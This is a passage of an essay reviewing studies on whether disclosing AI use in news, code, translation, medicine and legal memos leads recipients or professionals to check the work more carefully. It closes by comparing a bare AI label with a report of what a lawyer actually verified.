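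### News readers and their tokens

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, published in January 2026, is the most direct test of whether labels make readers check the work. Prajod and colleagues recruited 40 people around a research campus. Each read 12 short news articles, half about politics and half about lifestyle, in three sessions of four. ChatGPT had lightly edited some of the articles and largely written the others.

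Participants saw no labels in the first session. In the other two, half saw a one-line label, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool". The other half saw a paragraph that described the AI's role, stated that people had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. After each article, participants could spend a token to reveal its source, and they rated how fair, unbiased and accurate the article was. After each session, they decided whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet.

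| | No label | One-line label | Detailed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens spent per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Trust in the article, out of 15 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Participants checked sources more often with either label, but only the detailed label lowered their trust in the articles. That drop came from the lifestyle articles. On political articles, the detailed label barely changed trust, but token spending rose from 0.37 to 0.54 per article. Outlets that disclose AI use may therefore be able to prompt readers to check without making them more distrustful.

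But the study has several weaknesses. Six of the 40 participants failed to notice or read the label in at least one session, even though the researchers had told everyone to read it. The researchers excluded these six from the analysis, so the results describe only people who saw the labels. Readers who aren't told to look would presumably miss them more often. The remaining 34 participants were a small sample and all had some experience with AI tools, and not all the differences between labels were statistically significant.

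The session without labels also always came first. The researchers told participants that tokens were limited, although they were unlimited, so some people may have saved them early and used them later. Eight said they used a token because they had reached the last article. Labels may therefore not explain all of the increase.

Tokens were also of little use for checking because they revealed only the source's headline and its publisher's logo. Participants could see where a story came from but couldn't compare any claim with the original. In interviews, 22 participants said they had used tokens out of interest or curiosity, 19 mentioned trust, and only four mentioned the use of AI. A curious reader can still find a mistake, but someone who wants to know where a story came from is not necessarily verifying it.

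### Labels on code and translations

Programmers routinely review each other's code before anyone uses it, which makes their checking easier to study. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all of it, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Some participants saw a passage with the label, and others saw the same passage without it.

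Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by about 15 seconds (60%) on one complex passage. But their eyes moved across the code in steps of the same length, which suggests that they didn't read it any more closely. Many had said in interviews that they reviewed labelled code more thoroughly, so people's accounts of their own checking may not be reliable. The researchers had planted faults in the code but did not measure how many each person found, so the extra time may not have helped participants find any more of them.

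In an earlier laboratory study, *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), 28 programmers, mostly students, tried to repair faulty code written by GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool. The half who were told that AI had written the code fixed 57.7% of the bugs, compared with 44.6% for the others. Of the 14 who weren't told, 11 did not realise that the code came from AI.

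This is the best evidence that disclosure can lead to better checking, not just more of it. Knowing the source may have helped participants decide where to look, since some expected AI to make more mistakes in a program's overall logic than in its details. But all of them had been asked to find and fix bugs. A client who receives a memo hasn't been asked to check it, and may file it away even if it discloses AI use.

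The effect may also disappear where AI is routine. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four pieces of code, with a note stating whether the author had used AI. Almost all the engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves. Disclosed AI use had no detectable effect on their ratings of the code or its author, or on how many comments they left.

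This result is encouraging for authors who fear a trust penalty, but less so for anyone who hopes that labels will prompt checking, because the engineers did not examine the labelled code more critically either. Some may have missed the note, and the researchers did not test whether each engineer had noticed it. Engineers did mention AI more often in their written feedback when the note disclosed it (28 of 238 cases, against 7 of 236). They also responded to a different label, rating identical code lower when they believed a junior colleague had written it.

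Translators seem to react more strongly. *Human or machine?* (Cao and Zhou, 2026) reports an experiment in which 60 translation students rated and corrected translations. Half of the students received false information about which translations were human. Students edited more heavily and were more alert to errors when they believed AI had produced the text, even when the quality was the same. Some of that editing was probably wasted, since replacing one sound sentence with another doesn't make a translation more accurate.

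Labelling medical advice as AI-generated can make doctors more sceptical of it without protecting them from its mistakes. In a 2021 experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues, physicians read chest X-rays alongside diagnostic advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers attributed some of it to AI. Radiologists rated the quality of the advice lower when they thought it came from AI. But wrong advice made physicians' diagnoses less accurate whether it was attributed to AI or to a human.

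Sometimes the recipient can't check the work at all. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes an online discussion started by a rehabilitation clinician who had received an AI-generated discharge summary from another hospital. The summary was well written and listed the patient's medications, but it left out why the hospital had chosen an unusual combination of painkillers and whether the patient had had a seizure. The clinician already knew that AI had written it, but could not recover the missing reasoning by reading it more carefully.

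### Work without a label

Labels can also change how people treat work that doesn't carry one. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported an "implied truth effect", in which putting warnings on some false headlines leads people to rate headlines without warnings as more accurate. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) attributes the effect to people often treating content without a warning as if someone had verified it. It raises the same concern about AI labels, since human-made content usually carries none.

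There is some evidence that AI labels have this effect. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study in which labelling AI-generated pictures made people less likely to believe false claims shown with them, but more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made pictures. People also became more sceptical of true claims shown with labelled AI pictures. They seem to have used the label to judge whether the claim was true, although the label only described where the picture came from.

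Labels could therefore reduce checking overall if many professionals don't disclose their AI use. In the earlier example of 100 legal memos, 24 carried a notice and another 56 were AI-assisted but carried none.

Suppose that clients would check 31% of memos if nobody disclosed anything, and 42% of those with a notice. These are the news readers' rates, used here only as an illustration. Clients would then check between two and three more of the 24 disclosed memos because of the notices. But if they become just five percentage points less likely to check a memo without a notice, they would check almost three fewer of the 56 undisclosed ones, which cancels the gain. If lawyers who hide their AI use are less careful than those who disclose it, clients would also be shifting their checks toward the more careful lawyers.

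### Whether disclosing makes professionals more careful

A professional can check work once for everyone who relies on it. If 10,000 readers each spend a minute checking an article, together they spend about 167 hours on a task that a reporter might have finished in ten minutes. So the effect of disclosure on professionals may matter more than its effect on recipients.

The best-known warning comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a 2005 study by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore. Participants estimated the value of a jar of coins that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers with a better view gave them advice. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

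Advisers with an incentive to push estimates up gave inflated advice, and they inflated it more when the people they were advising knew about the incentive. Those people discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the additional bias, so disclosure made their estimates worse.

The researchers offered two explanations. Advisers may feel freer to exaggerate after a disclosure because the other person has been warned. They may also exaggerate to make up for how much they expect the other person to discount their advice.

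Later work was more favourable to disclosure. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Advisers were more likely to avoid the conflict if they would have to disclose it, which let them truthfully report that they had none. Disclosure worked better here because advisers could still change what they would have to disclose.

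These results apply only partly to AI use. A conflicted adviser profits from giving bad advice, whereas a lawyer who uses AI usually wants the memo to be right, and so has little reason to exaggerate a conclusion just because the client may discount it. Skipping the checks does save the lawyer time, though. A lawyer who has told a client that AI drafted a memo could easily feel less responsible for looking up every case, since the client knows to be careful. The feeling that a warning gives permission could therefore carry over from the coin-jar experiment, even though the motive to exaggerate mostly doesn't.

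The implications of the 2014 finding also depend on what professionals must disclose. If they must disclose AI use, the easiest way to have nothing to disclose is to stop using AI. That helps a client who objects to AI on principle, but it could harm one whose lawyer makes fewer mistakes with a model's help. If they must instead disclose what they checked, they have a reason to check the work, because admitting that they checked nothing would be embarrassing. Some courts require lawyers to sign certificates that work this way.

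These experiments did not involve AI, so they apply to AI disclosure only by analogy. To test its effect directly, researchers could give professionals an AI draft with planted errors. They could require some participants to disclose that they used AI, some to list what they had checked, and the rest to do neither, then count the errors left in each group's final version. Participants would also need realistic deadlines, since lack of time may affect checking more than any disclosure rule does.

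*Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (Farooq, Khan and Raza, 2026) illustrates the problem of time through interviews with teachers in Punjab, Pakistan. One teacher had AI write a 12-question exam paper and found that only three or four questions matched the textbook. He kept using AI for exams but compared every paper with the book. Another teacher, who had classes of 50 to 70 pupils and had lost a month of lessons to other duties, expected colleagues with such a backlog to stop considering whether AI's effects were good or bad. A disclosure rule would not give those teachers more time to check AI's work.

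### When the recipient has to do the checking

Some people disclose AI use but leave the checking to the recipient. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) surveyed Microsoft employees for *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* About 990 of them described good and bad ways for colleagues to use AI on work they would receive. Some resented being sent AI-generated documents with a note asking them to verify the contents. One wrote that it was "as if they're subcontracting the work to ME".

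Only 14 people (1.4%) raised this complaint, so the survey can't show that most recipients feel this way. But 18.9% made the broader complaint that when senders save effort with AI, readers have to do the work instead. By far the most common expectation, mentioned by 63.6%, was that colleagues should read and verify AI-assisted work before sending it. Only 11.9% wanted colleagues to disclose that they had used AI and how much, and 4.8% wanted to know what the sender had checked. Another 5.0% saw no need for special disclosure or thought not using AI was the real lapse.

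The question was open-ended, so the percentages show what came to mind first, and many people who didn't mention disclosure may still want it. The respondents were also colleagues at a technology company, and a patient may care more about AI use than someone who works with it all day.

Sending an unchecked document with a "please verify" note is still better than sending it without one, because the recipient then knows that nobody has checked it. This can be sensible between colleagues when the recipient is the expert or both understand that the document is a rough draft. It is much harder to justify to a client, who is paying the lawyer to know whether the memo is right.

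In *Learning from AVA*, Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026) studied an AI tool that answers questions using World Bank reports and links its claims to the relevant pages. In 20 interviews, policy and development professionals treated accuracy as non-negotiable but thought the need to disclose AI use depended on the situation. One saw no need to disclose it after a human reviewer had removed the risks, and another compared AI to a secretary who types a letter.

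These people had an interest in the answer because they would have to disclose, so their comments on the links are probably more useful. Seventeen of the 20 gave the links to pages the highest possible rating, although most followed them only for some claims, such as those that were surprising or included a specific number. A lawyer could similarly link every case in a memo to the passage that supports the advice. That would make checking quicker for the client whether or not AI was involved.

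Recipients may also take a disclosure of AI use as a statement about whether anyone reviewed the work. Farooq and colleagues interviewed one student, who accepted feedback in AI-generated wording if it reflected the teacher's own reading of the student's work, but rejected feedback the teacher had pasted in unread. The student could not have told from a plain AI label which kind it was. Farooq and colleagues therefore suggest telling recipients what the teacher checked and changed. They recommend experiments to test whether this affects trust, since one student's views are not enough to establish it.

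### A label and a report of review

The client with the lease problem could receive either of these disclosures with her memo.

The first is a bare label: "AI helped to prepare this memo."

The other disclosure lists what the sender has and hasn't checked: "An AI model drafted this memo. I read all four cases it cites and confirmed that they support the advice and that no later court has overturned them. I checked the notice period against your lease. I have not confirmed the landlord's costs of finding a new tenant, which come from your email."

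| What the client wants to know | Bare label | Report of review |
|---|---|---|
| How much did AI do? | Anything from correcting commas to writing the whole memo | It wrote the draft |
| Has anyone checked the cases? | She can't tell | Her lawyer read all four |
| What should she check herself? | Possibly everything | The landlord's costs |
| What could she hold the lawyer to later? | Only that AI helped | Each check the lawyer claims to have made |

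A label saying that AI was used gives the client a reason to worry, but she can act on it only by asking more questions or repeating work she has paid for. From a report of what the lawyer checked, she can see the one figure that nobody has confirmed, and she may be better placed than the lawyer to confirm it. The lawyer can write the report in a minute or two if the checks are done. A lawyer who skipped them has to do them, admit to skipping them, or lie, and a regulator could compare a false report with the lawyer's research records.

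The report would probably also lead the client to check less of the memo herself, which is reasonable if the report is true but dangerous otherwise. Even an honest report can be wrong, because reviewers make mistakes. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes a study in which AI and human reviewers extracted hospital quality measures from records, and the human was wrong in nearly half the cases where the two disagreed.

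Reports like this can't cover everything either. The lawyer can confirm that four cases exist and support the advice, but nobody can easily test a statement like "I considered whether the memo concedes too much." The client still depends on the lawyer's judgment on that question, as she would if no AI were involved.

The wording of a disclosure also has to be specific. According to *Regulating the drafting fiction*, official guidance on AI note-takers consistently requires clinicians to verify the notes but differs on what this involves. One document requires them to confirm that the information is "true, accurate, and complete", while another makes them responsible for the quality of the summary and warns of invented diagnoses. A doctor who writes only "I have verified this note" could have read it quickly or compared it line by line with the recording.

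If firms paste the same report into every memo, it will become as uninformative as a label. The detailed label in the news experiment included a general assurance that people had reviewed the article, but trust still fell. The assurance named no fact that anyone had checked, so readers had little reason to believe it. Researchers have not yet tested whether a specific report would do better.

A lawyer could also leave out the first sentence and report only the checks. That would serve a client who cares only about accuracy, and the same approach would work for a memo written by a junior colleague. But the illustrator who objects to AI would learn that her lawyer had read four cases without learning that a model had written the advice.
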